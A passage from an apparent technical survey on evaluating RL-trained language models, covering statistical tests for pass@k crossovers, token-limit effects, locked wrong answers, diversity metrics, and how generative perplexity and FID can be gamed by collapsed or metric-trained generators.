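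On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model was well ahead of the RLVR models on pass@$k$ at large $k$ and on Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%, but it had lost much of that coverage by a threshold of 2.5%. The ranking of RLVR methods also depends on the metric. On a set of integration problems, GRPO came first on pass@1 (59.7%) and Cover@0.2 (66.0%), but scored only 48.7% on Cover@0.8, behind KL-Cov (56.3%) and PPO (55.7%).

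The curves still cross under Cover@τ, though. Dragoi and colleagues prove that a model at least as good on Cover@τ at every threshold is also at least as good on pass@k at every $k$, so if the pass@k curves cross, the Cover@τ curves must too. Like pass@k, Cover@τ depends only on success rates, so it scores a valid solution that appears in 1% of attempts the same as a lucky guess that appears equally often. The valid solution is useful to someone with a reliable checker and a budget of 256 attempts, because it will appear at least once 92% of the time.

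### A test for the whole curve

All these explanations assume that there is a crossing to explain. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tests that assumption with the difference between the two curves on the same problems:

$$D(k)=\text{pass@}k^{\text{RL}}-\text{pass@}k^{\text{base}}.$$

For each problem, Yang estimates both models' pass@k and takes the difference. The average difference over all $m$ problems is the estimate $\hat D(k)$, and the spread of the differences gives its standard error $\hat\sigma(k)$. Using the same problems for both models removes the variation that comes from some problems being hard for both models.

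Researchers who report uncertainty usually draw a separate error bar at each $k$. A 95% error bar is reliable at one $k$ chosen in advance, but a crossing involves at least two, which researchers typically pick after looking at the curve. The estimates at $k=100$ and $k=101$ also reuse the same attempts and are almost perfectly correlated, so fifty points in a row below zero may reflect a single unlucky sample. Treating every $k$ as an independent test and applying the standard Bonferroni correction is too conservative. In one of Yang's simulations, it halved the chance of detecting a real loss, from 22% to 11%.

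Yang's remedy is to estimate the correlation from the data:

1. Draw one random number from a standard normal distribution for each problem.
2. Multiply the problem's deviation from the average, $\hat D_i(k)-\hat D(k)$, by that number at every $k$. Here $\hat D_i(k)$ is the difference for problem $i$.
3. Average over the problems to get a simulated error curve, divide it by $\hat\sigma(k)$, and record its largest absolute value.
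4. Repeat this 4,000 times and take the 95th percentile, $c$.

Because each problem keeps the same random number at every $k$, the simulated errors at neighbouring $k$ are correlated, as the real ones are. The band $\hat D(k)\pm c\,\hat\sigma(k)$ should contain the entire true curve about 95% of the time, and in Yang's simulations it did in 94.4% to 95.2% of cases. In one comparison up to $k=128$, $c$ was 2.55. A separate 95% error bar at each $k$ would use 1.96, and a Bonferroni correction would use about 3.55.

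A crossing counts as proven only if the whole band is above zero at some $k$ and below zero at some larger $k$. The gain at the smaller $k$ matters because a model that is worse at every $k$ also loses at large $k$, without any crossing. Yang also runs a one-sided test for a loss at any $k$, which is somewhat easier to pass.

### Nine public models

Yang applied the test to nine public RLVR models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Half of the 1,000 problems came from MATH-500 and half from the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the nine models. Six of the estimated curves crossed, but only one crossing passed the test, for a 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model. That model's band fell below zero only from 114 attempts onward, and by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result is not statistically significant after correction for testing several models, because its p-value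 of 0.017 is above the corrected threshold of 0.0125.

Four of the nine models, including that one, were among those Yue and colleagues had used as evidence of sharpening. All four curves crossed in the same direction, with p-values for a loss of 0.017, 0.050, 0.15 and 0.41. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent tests, gives about 0.011 for the four together. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the tests used the same problems and so weren't independent. Still, the lack of proof for each crossing doesn't show that the models lost nothing.

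The test also misses many real crossings at this sample size. Yang simulated data from a model fitted to ProRL's results at 16,000 tokens, in which ProRL does fall behind. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts per problem, the test detected the crossing only 14% of the time.

Yang also didn't retest Minerva, where the nine-point gap is more than three times the largest late loss among the nine models. Minerva has 272 problems, so the gap is a net loss of about 24 problems. If the RLVR model lost 34 problems and gained 10, for example, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.4 points, and noise would be unlikely to explain it.

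### How the token limit changes the verdict

Most evaluations mark an attempt wrong if it reaches the token limit before giving an answer. Base models often write longer or less disciplined solutions than RLVR models, so the limit hurts them more. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against its base at three limits on the same 1,000 problems. (The "base" here is itself a distilled reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.)

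| Token limit | Base attempts cut off | DeepScaleR attempts cut off | Difference at one attempt | Difference at the largest $k$ | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 points (k = 64) | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 points (k = 256) | visible, not proven |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 points (k = 64) | proven |

About 60% of DeepScaleR's gain at one attempt disappears when the token limit rises from 8,000 to 32,000. For a user limited to 8,000 tokens, the larger gain is real, because finishing within the limit is part of the task. But the larger gain isn't evidence that DeepScaleR's reasoning improved that much, and the low limit hides the loss at many attempts.

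A tight token limit can also hurt the RLVR model more than the base model. On programming problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off 50% of the base model's attempts and 61% to 82% of those from DeepScaleR and ProRL. Both RLVR models then did significantly worse than the base at every $k$ up to 64. At 8,000 tokens, both had a higher pass@1 than the base, and neither had a statistically significant loss.

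Raising the token limit doesn't always help a model finish its attempts. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its attempts at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000. Its RLVR versions scored higher than it at every $k$ tested, but much of their advantage may come from having learned to stop.

The prompt can handicap a base model in a similar way. In *Steepest Paths First*, Lin, Fang and Yan (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a prompt template that makes it skip its usual thinking stage. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 44.0% to 70.4% after 40 steps. With thinking allowed, the original model scored 71.4% on another set of problems from the same collection, and a later RLVR checkpoint scored 77.4%. Most of the apparent gain with the first template therefore came from restoring performance the template had suppressed.

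Yue and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as the RLVR models, without worked examples, and note that the base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Such answers lower pass@1 a lot but lower pass@128 less, because one well-formatted solution in 128 attempts is enough. A better prompt for the base model would probably shrink the RLVR model's gain at one attempt, but it wouldn't remove the loss at many attempts.

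### New problems with 32,000 tokens

Half the problems behind DeepScaleR's proven crossing at 32,000 tokens came from its own training data, and neither half alone was enough to prove the crossing. Yang therefore collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with that training data, and decided on the analysis before sampling. Four RLVR models and their two base models made 128 attempts at each problem.

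| Model | pass@1, base → RLVR | Difference at 128 attempts | First loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 60% → 68% | −2.0 points | between 11 and 61 attempts |
| ProRL, 1.5B | 60% → 72% | −2.1 points | between 12 and 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 74% → 80% | +0.8 points | none proven |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 74% → 78% | −0.1 points | none proven |

Both 1.5B models gain at one attempt and lose at many, and both results remain statistically significant after correction for testing four models. The net losses are small, at 21 and 22 problems out of 1,060, and Yang traces them to a few problems on which the RLVR model converges on a wrong answer.

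The token limit still cut off 7.8% of the base model's attempts, compared with 0.7% of DeepScaleR's. If some of the base model's cut-off attempts would have succeeded with more tokens, the true late loss is larger than the table shows and the early gain is smaller. DeepScaleR's crossing remains proven if up to 83% of the base model's failed, cut-off attempts would have been correct. Above 83%, the early gain is no longer proven.

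ProRL's result suggests that longer training isn't enough to prevent a loss, at least on competition maths. It doesn't rule out an expansion in the other domains ProRL trained on. At 16,000 tokens, ProRL's crossing had been visible but far from statistically significant (p = 0.20), so Yang's stricter test strengthened the case for a loss in this model.

The 7B results are harder to interpret. AceReason's lead over its base is proven only up to 33 attempts, and either model could still fall behind after 128. Yang checked for overlap only with DeepScaleR's training data, so the 7B models may have trained on some of these problems, which could hide a loss. The 7B models also differ from the 1.5B models in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason they held up, especially since Yue and colleagues found their nine-point gap in a 32B model.

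### More problems or more attempts?

In Yang's simulations, a test of whether DeepScaleR falls behind at 16,000 tokens detected the loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts per model on each problem. With 1,000 problems and 512 attempts per model on each, it detected the loss only 49% of the time. Both designs use about a million attempts in total.

The reason is that the error in $\hat D(k)$ has two sources:

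$$\operatorname{Var}\hat D(k)=\frac{1}{m}\Big[\underbrace{\text{variance between problems}}_{\text{some gain, some lose}}+\underbrace{\text{sampling noise within problems}}_{\text{limited attempts}}\Big].$$

Adding problems reduces both terms, but adding attempts per problem reduces only the second, the noise within problems. Suppose the variance between problems is 0.04 and the noise within them is 0.02. With 1,000 problems, the standard error is 0.77 percentage points. Unlimited attempts at those problems would lower it to 0.63, but doubling the number of problems would lower it to 0.55.

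The AIME result has the same limit at a smaller scale. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 attempts per problem but used only 30 problems. The base model solved four that the RLVR model didn't, and the RLVR model solved none that the base model didn't. If each of those four had been equally likely to be solved by either model alone, the base model would have been the one to solve all four one time in 16. More attempts at the same 30 problems would do little to show how the models compare on other competition problems.

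Estimating pass@256 directly requires at least 256 attempts per problem. Yang recommends drawing enough attempts to cover the largest $k$ of interest and using any further attempts on new problems. An 80% chance of detecting a loss as small as ProRL's at 16,000 tokens requires about 8,000 problems, with 256 attempts by each model at each problem.

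## What causes a real loss at many attempts, and what does pass@k miss?

DeepScaleR and ProRL, the two small RLVR models with confirmed crossings, beat their shared base model at one attempt but lose to it at 128. Yang found that problems that were equally hard for the base model often differed widely in difficulty after training, and that the trained model almost always fails on a few of them. This pattern is less uniform than the common explanation that RLVR makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder.

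### Equally hard problems that end far apart

The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved the first 105 times in 128 attempts and never solved the second. Chance can't explain a gap that large. When Yang split ProRL's attempts into two halves of 64, ProRL solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 times in the other.

These two problems are extreme cases of a general pattern. Across the 1,060 competition problems, 38% of ProRL's success rates were further from the average for their difficulty than sampling noise should allow, compared with about 5% expected from noise alone. Yang ran a related test on 20 sets of results, including programming problems and a model with only supervised fine-tuning, and found variation beyond sampling noise in all of them.

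The spread of success rates across problems matters because pass@k is a concave function of each problem's success rate. Raising an already adequate rate increases pass@k only a little, but cutting a rate to near zero lowers it a lot. With 256 attempts, a success rate of 0.01 gives a 92% chance of at least one correct answer, and a rate of 0.0001 gives 2.5%. If two problems both start at 0.01, and training triples one rate and cuts the other to 0.0001, their average success rate rises to about 0.015 while their average pass@256 falls from 92% to about 51%.

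| | Success rate (pass@1) | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Each problem before training | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| First problem after training | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Second problem after training | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| Average after training | 0.015 | 0.51 |

The average pass@1 improves by half while pass@256 falls from 0.92 to 0.51. If both problems had moved to 0.015, pass@256 would have improved to 0.98. In general, if $Q$ is the success rate after training, Jensen's inequality gives

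$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-Q)^k\big]\le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[Q]\big)^k,$$

so for a given average success rate, spread can only lower pass@k.

### Do hard problems get harder on average?

To test the common explanation, Yang fitted a line relating the log-odds of success before and after training. A slope above 1 would mean that problems below some break-even success rate get worse. Fitting a single curve gave slopes of 1.24 for DeepScaleR and 1.81 for ProRL, with break-even rates of about 3% and 4%. But a single curve has to fit both the many problems that improved and the few that dropped to zero. When the fit allowed for spread, the slopes fell to 0.96 and 0.84, so hard problems improved on average.

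However, the second fit treats extra zeros as a separate group, so its slope describes only the remaining problems. With the zeros included, the average for the very hardest problems is slightly worse than the base model's.

Yang also recalculated pass@k after replacing each spread of success rates with its average. ProRL's loss at many attempts disappeared. DeepScaleR's loss began at 51 attempts instead of 23, and at 128 attempts it shrank from 2.0 percentage points to 0.5. In these fitted models, spread explains all of ProRL's loss and about three quarters of DeepScaleR's.

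### A few problems locked onto one wrong answer

With 128 attempts per problem, the loss at $k=128$ is a count of problems. The base model solved 33 problems that DeepScaleR never did, and DeepScaleR solved 12 that the base model never did. For ProRL, the numbers are 33 and 11. Yang calls the problems that only the base model solved "locked". They make up about 3% of the total for these two models, and 2% to 3% for the other models with a visible crossing that Yang examined this way.

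Removing the locked problems necessarily makes the crossing disappear, because the only differences left at 128 attempts are problems that the trained model gained. Some of the 33 are probably due to bad luck. If both models have a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the trained model has a 37% chance of failing all 128 times. Among the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once, ProRL never solved 44% and DeepScaleR never solved 59%, so ProRL's figure is close to what luck would produce. In the rest of that group, the median success rate was seven times the base model's, which luck doesn't explain.

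The wrong answers are better evidence. More than 99% of the attempts at locked problems ended normally with a properly formatted answer, so neither the token limit nor bad formatting explains the failures. Yang also found no correct answers that the checker had missed. A single wrong answer accounted for 51% to 58% of the attempts, compared with 32% on equally hard problems that weren't locked. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

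In an earlier evaluation of ProRL with a limit of 16,000 tokens, the repeated answer's share was 88%. Yang drew 4,352 attempts at each of the 22 locked problems from that evaluation, and 13 still had no correct answer. For the other nine, a correct answer had become rare but not impossible.

Yang then tested whether a good start would help. For each of nine locked problems, ProRL received the opening of a correct solution from the base model and continued it 32 times.

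| Length of the correct opening | Correct continuations |
|---|---|
| 8 to 128 tokens | 0% |
| 512 tokens | 0.7% |
| 2,048 tokens | 2.3% |
| 4,096 tokens | 17.2% |

An opening of 4,096 tokens contains nearly the whole solution, yet five of the problems still had no success. The error therefore isn't confined to a bad first step. In one case, a trained model's reasoning found the overlap between regions that leads to the right answer, 179/250, then dropped it and returned to 89/125, the answer it gave in 125 of 128 attempts. (Some of the failures may have a duller cause, since ProRL had to continue text unlike its own.)

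### Why would training lock in a wrong answer?

The KL-regularised optimum doesn't predict any locking. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, it multiplies the odds of success on every problem by the same factor:

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the success rates before and after training. Every problem that the base model can solve gets easier, so pass@k improves at every $k$. A real loss means that training has missed this optimum, which is easy to do on test problems because the model received no reward for them.

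Yang considers a variant in which training also sharpens the base model's distribution, raising each output's probability to a power above 1. The effect on the correct answer then depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the base model answers each of two problems correctly 10% of the time. On the first problem, the other 90% goes to one wrong answer, and on the second, it is spread over 90 wrong answers with 1% each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them makes the correct answer 1.2% likely on the first problem and 53% likely on the second. A reward would raise both figures, but the first would still be much lower.

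This fits the locked problems on which the base model already favoured the same wrong answer. It doesn't obviously explain the other half.

### Controlled runs to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to show what causes a loss, so Yang trained five models from one starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO for 100 updates. Three of these sampled groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts respectively, and the fourth used groups of 4 with a tenth of the KL penalty. The fifth used supervised fine-tuning on solutions to 1,405 of the same 8,000 training problems.

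Each model made 256 attempts at each of 3,000 new problems, then 4,096 fresh attempts at each of the 700 hardest. The table shows differences from the starting checkpoint in percentage points.

| Model | First behind at | Difference at 4,096 attempts (95% band) | p-value for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 214 attempts | −0.33 (−0.97 to +0.30) | 0.043 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 178 attempts | −0.57 (−1.22 to +0.09) | 0.008 |
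| GRPO, groups of 16 | 234 attempts | −0.53 (−1.21 to +0.14) | 0.045 |
| GRPO, weak KL penalty | 216 attempts | −0.47 (−1.10 to +0.17) | 0.075 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never | +0.80 (+0.23 to +1.37) | 1.00 |

All four GRPO models fall behind near 200 attempts and are still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. Only the model with groups of 8 has a proven crossing, and only its p-value remains significant after correcting for testing four models. At 4,096 attempts, every GRPO model's band includes zero, so the claim that these models stay behind depends on four small estimates agreeing and is less well established than the supervised model's lead.

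Supervised fine-tuning improved pass@1 by only 12 points, compared with 23 for GRPO with groups of 8. It also learned from worked solutions, while the GRPO models learned only from their own attempts and a check of the final answer. Its advantage at large $k$ could come more from the worked solutions than from the training method.

The GRPO models' answers also became much less varied. In 256 attempts per problem, the starting checkpoint gave an average of 18.2 different final answers, the supervised model 8.6, and the GRPO models 4.0 to 4.4. On a problem that called for Chebyshev's inequality, the starting checkpoint found the right bound once in 256 attempts and the supervised model found it 39 times. The GRPO models never found it, and more than 80% of their attempts gave the answer from a normal approximation.

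Yang attributes such cases to groups in which no attempt is correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attempts in such a group get equal rewards, so their advantages are zero and the wrong answer isn't reinforced. The shift probably comes from updates on other problems, which change the same parameters.

These results also show that extrapolating pass@k can mislead. Success rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 both usually produce no correct answer in 256 attempts, but in 4,096 attempts the first gives a 98% chance of at least one and the second gives 4%. A statistical model fitted to the first 256 attempts predicted that GRPO with groups of 4 would be ahead at 4,096 and supervised fine-tuning behind, but the measured result was the reverse.

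### Different changes in variety, similar pass@k

Pass@k can also miss a change in variety altogether, because for each problem it depends only on the success rate. Rath and colleagues looked for a case of this in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 school maths problems from GSM8K that it could solve sometimes but not always. One method was GRPO without a KL penalty. The other was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws eight attempts at a problem, keeps the shortest correct one and trains on it as an ordinary example. They also ran rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

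They trained each version with three random seeds and tested it with 32 attempts at each of 100 new GSM8K problems. Token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and answer entropy measures how evenly its final answers are spread.

| | Rejection sampling | Rejection sampling with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
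| Change in different answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| pass@1 | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| pass@8 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| pass@32 | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.969 |

All three diversity measures fell with GRPO and rose with rejection sampling for every seed. Pass@8 and pass@32 didn't differ detectably between the methods, although the test could have missed a difference of two or three points.

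A GSM8K problem has only one correct answer, so any additional distinct answers are wrong. The same problem arose with Olmo 3, where part of the drop in variety came from fewer errors. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers per problem, the share that were distinct was 0.873 for GRPO and 0.898 and 0.892 for the two rejection-sampling versions. Most of the large gap in the table therefore came from differences in accuracy.

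They also compared only the correct solutions, measuring the share of three-word sequences that weren't repeats. GRPO scored 0.436, and the other two scored 0.512 and 0.509. GRPO's solutions were longer, which lowers this score, but cutting every solution to at most 157 words still left a gap of 14%. GRPO also had about 11% more correct solutions to pool, and pooling more text produces more repeats, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap. The score measures wording, so it doesn't show that GRPO's solutions used fewer methods.

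Including the starting checkpoint changes the comparison between GRPO and rejection sampling. On GSM8K, GRPO improved pass@1 by about five points, while rejection sampling lowered it by one or two, so its extra variety came with extra errors. On 100 of the harder problems in MATH-500, the starting checkpoint scored above every trained model at every $k$ tested. Rejection sampling trailed it by 3 to 3.5 points at up to four attempts, and these gaps were statistically significant. GRPO trailed it by 0.7 points at one attempt and 3.7 at 16, but neither gap was statistically significant. GRPO beat rejection sampling at one and two attempts on these problems, which would look like an improvement if the starting checkpoint hadn't been tested.

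This is a small study, with one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 100 test problems in each of these comparisons and three seeds (two for the checks on correct and wrong answers). The two methods also differ in several ways, such as that rejection sampling favours short solutions and doesn't train on failed attempts, so the results don't show which difference changed the variety.

### Does GRPO raise or lower entropy?

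*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect on token entropy. GRPO raised it from 0.378 to 0.401 in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and from 0.100 to 0.291 in Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. But in *QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026), models trained with three methods closely related to GRPO ended with entropies of only 0.05 to 0.07.

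One candidate explanation is clipping, which limits how much GRPO rewards a change in a token's probability. Kim and colleagues applied the limit to increases above 28%, and Rath and colleagues to increases above 20%. A looser limit helps rare tokens become more common. Clipping can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO, one of the three relatives, also has a looser limit and still ended at 0.07.

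Average entropy can also rise because a model uses words of doubt more often, even if it always reaches the same answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, GRPO made Qwen3-8B's short answers much longer and added words such as "wait" and "maybe". In the seven-billion-parameter model, entropy at such words averaged 1.34 before training, compared with 0.385 overall.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) found that token entropy can also be misleading. The paper compares GRPO with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has a correct attempt in its prompt. That attempt is usually a common kind of solution, and the copy favours attempts that resemble it. Even the ideal result of this training can therefore make common solutions more dominant, whereas the ideal result of RLVR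 with a KL penalty does not.

On science questions, GRPO had the lowest token entropy but the best pass@16. With Qwen3-8B, self-distillation had a slightly higher pass@1 than GRPO (72.7% against 71.9%) but a lower pass@16 (78.7% against 83.6%). But the questions were multiple-choice, so GRPO's advantage at pass@16 may partly come from more varied guessing.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a path-finding task, where they could count the different kinds of route. Adding a diversity bonus to GRPO clearly increased that count, but the versions with and without the bonus couldn't be distinguished by token entropy. So even if researchers established whether GRPO raises or lowers token entropy, they still wouldn't know whether it makes solutions more or less varied.

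### Counting distinct correct solutions

Lee and colleagues propose a more direct metric, the unique correct count, or UCC@k. The evaluator groups a problem's correct solutions by similarity and estimates how many groups would appear among $k$ attempts:

$$\text{UCC@}k=\sum_j\left(1-\binom{n-s_j}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts drawn and $s_j$ the number of solutions in group $j$. Suppose two models each solve a problem in 128 of 256 attempts. One always writes the same solution, and the other writes eight different ones, 16 times each. Both have a pass@32 of almost exactly 1, but their UCC@32 is 1.0 and 7.1.

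The difference can be just as large in practice. On MATH-500, a model trained with GRPO and one trained with GPG, a simpler relative, had almost the same pass@1 (70.0% and 69.0%) and pass@256 (90.0% and 90.4%). But UCC@256 was 16 for the GRPO model and 73 for the GPG model. Accuracy can't explain this gap, because the GPG model has the higher count despite its lower pass@1.

The absolute numbers are less meaningful. A typical maths problem doesn't have 73 different solution methods, and Lee and colleagues group solutions by text similarity, so many of the "unique" ones are probably rewordings. UCC@k also depends on accuracy. At $k=1$ it equals the success rate, and at small $k$ it mostly reflects how often the model is right. Dividing the number of groups by the number of correct solutions, or comparing equal numbers of correct solutions, would reduce this dependence.

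### Interpreting a loss at many attempts

A proven loss in pass@k means that the model has become less likely to solve some problems within $k$ attempts, and that gains on other problems don't make up for it. DeepScaleR's loss at 128 attempts is compatible with better results on most hard problems, and with 12 problems that only DeepScaleR solved. The loss doesn't show how many ways the model can solve the remaining problems.

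To find the cause, an evaluator can list the problems that only the base model solved and read the trained model's answers. One wrong answer repeated in most attempts suggests locking. Scattered wrong answers on problems that the base model solved only once suggest bad luck. Fresh attempts by both models would help confirm this.

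## When do collapse and overfitting escape both kinds of metric?

DeepScaleR's loss at 128 attempts was visible because pass@1 and pass@128 moved in opposite directions. A developer can miss the problem when the model gets worse but every reported metric improves or stays flat. The simplest case is a report with two metrics that seem complementary but are both averages over single outputs.

### Two text scores that ignore repetition

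Most language models write one token at a time, so an evaluator can calculate the exact probability they assign to a piece of real text. Diffusion language models revise a whole text over many steps, which makes this calculation impractical. Researchers who build them usually report generative perplexity instead. They generate texts, calculate the probability of each token under a fixed model, typically GPT-2 Large, and take the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Lower scores are better, but repeating a word also lowers the score by making the text predictable. Researchers therefore usually add token entropy, which measures how evenly each text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary.

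Token entropy and generative perplexity are both per-sample metrics, although token entropy looks like a diversity score. They score each text separately, so a thousand copies of a text score the same as one copy.

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, showed this with 3,000 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They gradually replaced the texts with copies of a single one. When all 3,000 were identical, generative perplexity had improved from 14.1 to 8.9, while token entropy had stayed at about 5.44.

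The improvement depends on which text they copied, because a set of identical texts has the same perplexity as a single copy. Here that was 8.9, but copying a text with a perplexity of 20 would have worsened the score. Generative perplexity therefore doesn't always favour repetition. However, a model usually collapses onto text to which it assigns high probability, and GPT-2 will often assign high probability to the same text.

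The metric that Kornhardt and colleagues propose is also called SOL. A fixed language model processes each text, and its internal activations at the tokens form a cloud of points. SOL projects the cloud onto a random line, sorts the projected values and combines them with random weights into one number per text. It then measures the distance between the spread of these numbers for generated texts and for real texts, averaged over many random lines and weights. Copies of a text all get the same number, so the distance rose sharply as copies replaced the originals.

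SOL can't identify mode collapse by itself. The researchers started with a mixture of world news and sport articles, and the distance grew both when they removed the sport articles and when they added articles on two other topics.

### Why total collapse gives the best perplexity

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain the problem by splitting the expected score into two terms. With $G$ for the generator's distribution and $R$ for the scorer's,

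$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\log R(x)]=H(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. Ordinary perplexity has the same form, but it scores real text under the model being tested. Its entropy term belongs to the real text and is the same for every model, so only the fit matters. In generative perplexity the entropy belongs to the generator, and losing variety improves the score.

Repeating the best output optimizes this metric, as it does any average over single outputs. Suppose the scorer gives two possible texts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A generator that matches these probabilities has an expected negative log-probability of 0.673, where lower is better. One that always returns the first text gets 0.511, so it scores better than a perfect copy of the scorer.

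Franca and Tong built four untrained generators to show that text can have low perplexity without making sense. One of them, Periodic-400, repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency and gives the same output every time. Another, Mirror-5000, fills the first half of the text with random common tokens and then repeats that half.

The table compares these two with real text and three trained models. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences the outputs share with each other, and lower values mean more variety. MAUVE, a population metric, compares generated and real texts using GPT-2's features, and its best value is 1.

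| OpenWebText | Generative perplexity | Token entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Ordinary language model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |

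Periodic-400 has a better generative perplexity than 11 of the 12 trained models in the comparison. This is probably because its list fits about two and a half times into a 1,024-token text, so GPT-2 can predict the second pass from the first. Token entropy doesn't detect the repetition because the text uses 400 tokens about equally often.

CoBit-M is the more worrying case because it is a real model. Its perplexity and token entropy are close to those of real text, but its outputs overlap about ten times as much as real texts do. More denoising steps improved its perplexity but increased the overlap. Nemotron, a language model that judged pairs of texts, ranked CoBit-M third of the 12 trained models. People who compared 35-word openings ranked it ninth, but the study had only 300 comparisons, so the exact rank is unreliable. Neither kind of judge could have penalised repetition across the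 whole set of outputs.

Another diffusion model, ELF-B, also got better perplexity with more steps, but its problem was repetition within each text, which token entropy did detect.

### Entropy at each position

Position-wise entropy is a partial remedy. The evaluator calculates the entropy of the first tokens across all outputs, does the same for each later position, and averages the results. If all the outputs are the same, the average is zero.

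This metric ignores how the positions relate to each other. Suppose a model writes only two tokens. If it produces AA and BB equally often, each position has one bit of entropy, just as it would if the model produced AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. The second model has twice as many outputs. In general, for texts of length $L$,

$$H(G)=L\,H_{\text{pos}}-\mathrm{TC},$$

where $H_{\text{pos}}$ is the position-wise entropy and TC, the total correlation, measures how strongly the positions depend on each other. Position-wise entropy therefore gives only an upper limit on variety. Mirror-5000 gets past it, since copying the first half of a text into the second doesn't make any single position less varied.

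Position-wise entropy can also fail to detect a partial collapse. If a model had memorised 1,000 unrelated articles and returned them at random, a sample of 1,024 texts would have nearly normal position-wise entropy, but a search for duplicates would find almost 400.

To judge the quality of single texts, Franca and Tong favour comparisons by a language model such as Nemotron, reported with both entropies. To measure agreement with real text, they also recommend several population metrics, including MAUVE and one based on compression. The compression metric fits one compressor to real text and another to generated text, then counts the extra bits each uses on the other's text. Extra bits on real text suggest that the generator leaves out some kinds of text, and extra bits on generated text suggest that it writes unrealistic text.

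The choice of feature network matters more than the distance formula, which is the reason for using several population metrics. With one network, four distances ranked the models almost identically, but changing the network moved one model from second place to ninth.

### Training an image generator on FID

A population metric does not protect against collapse or overfitting if the developer trains on it. Training SiT on FID improved its FID to 5.8. Yang, Geng and colleagues later fine-tuned image generators on a Fréchet distance until the generated images scored better than real photographs (*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, 2026).

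Training directly on FID is difficult because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, while a training batch has about a thousand. Yang and colleagues keep running averages of the generated features' means and covariances over many batches. They calculate the Fréchet distance from these averages but pass the gradient only through the current batch. For pMF-B, a small one-step image generator, training on single batches worsened FID from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running averages, FID improved to 0.81.

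The 50,000 real photographs in ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 measured against the training photographs. Larger models trained to minimize this distance reached 0.72. In the same comparison, a dozen results from generators without this training were also below 1.68, and the best was 1.01. Researchers have chosen designs by their FID for years, so these generators may have overfitted to it indirectly.

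Generated images can get a better FID than real photographs because FID compares only means and covariances. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted 512 images of random noise until their Inception features matched the mean and covariance of real images. They still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real images. Much of the 58.6 is error from the small sample, which Chen could cancel in the noise images by adjusting them as a group, so the result doesn't show that noise would beat photographs in a sample of 50,000.

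Another of Chen's tests, which doesn't have this weakness, used an artificial distribution with two clusters and the same mean and covariance as the features of CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. With 2,000 samples, the FID between the artificial distribution and the real features was 24.5, and the FID between two sets of real features was 24.3. With 25,000 samples, the values were 2.00 and 1.99. More samples reduced the error, but FID still didn't distinguish the two distributions.

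### What other feature networks found

Yang and colleagues also measured the Fréchet distance with five other networks. They divided each distance by that of the validation photographs, so the validation photographs score 1, and a model that scores 2 produces images twice as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs are. The table gives results for pMF-B. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images with captions, and MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

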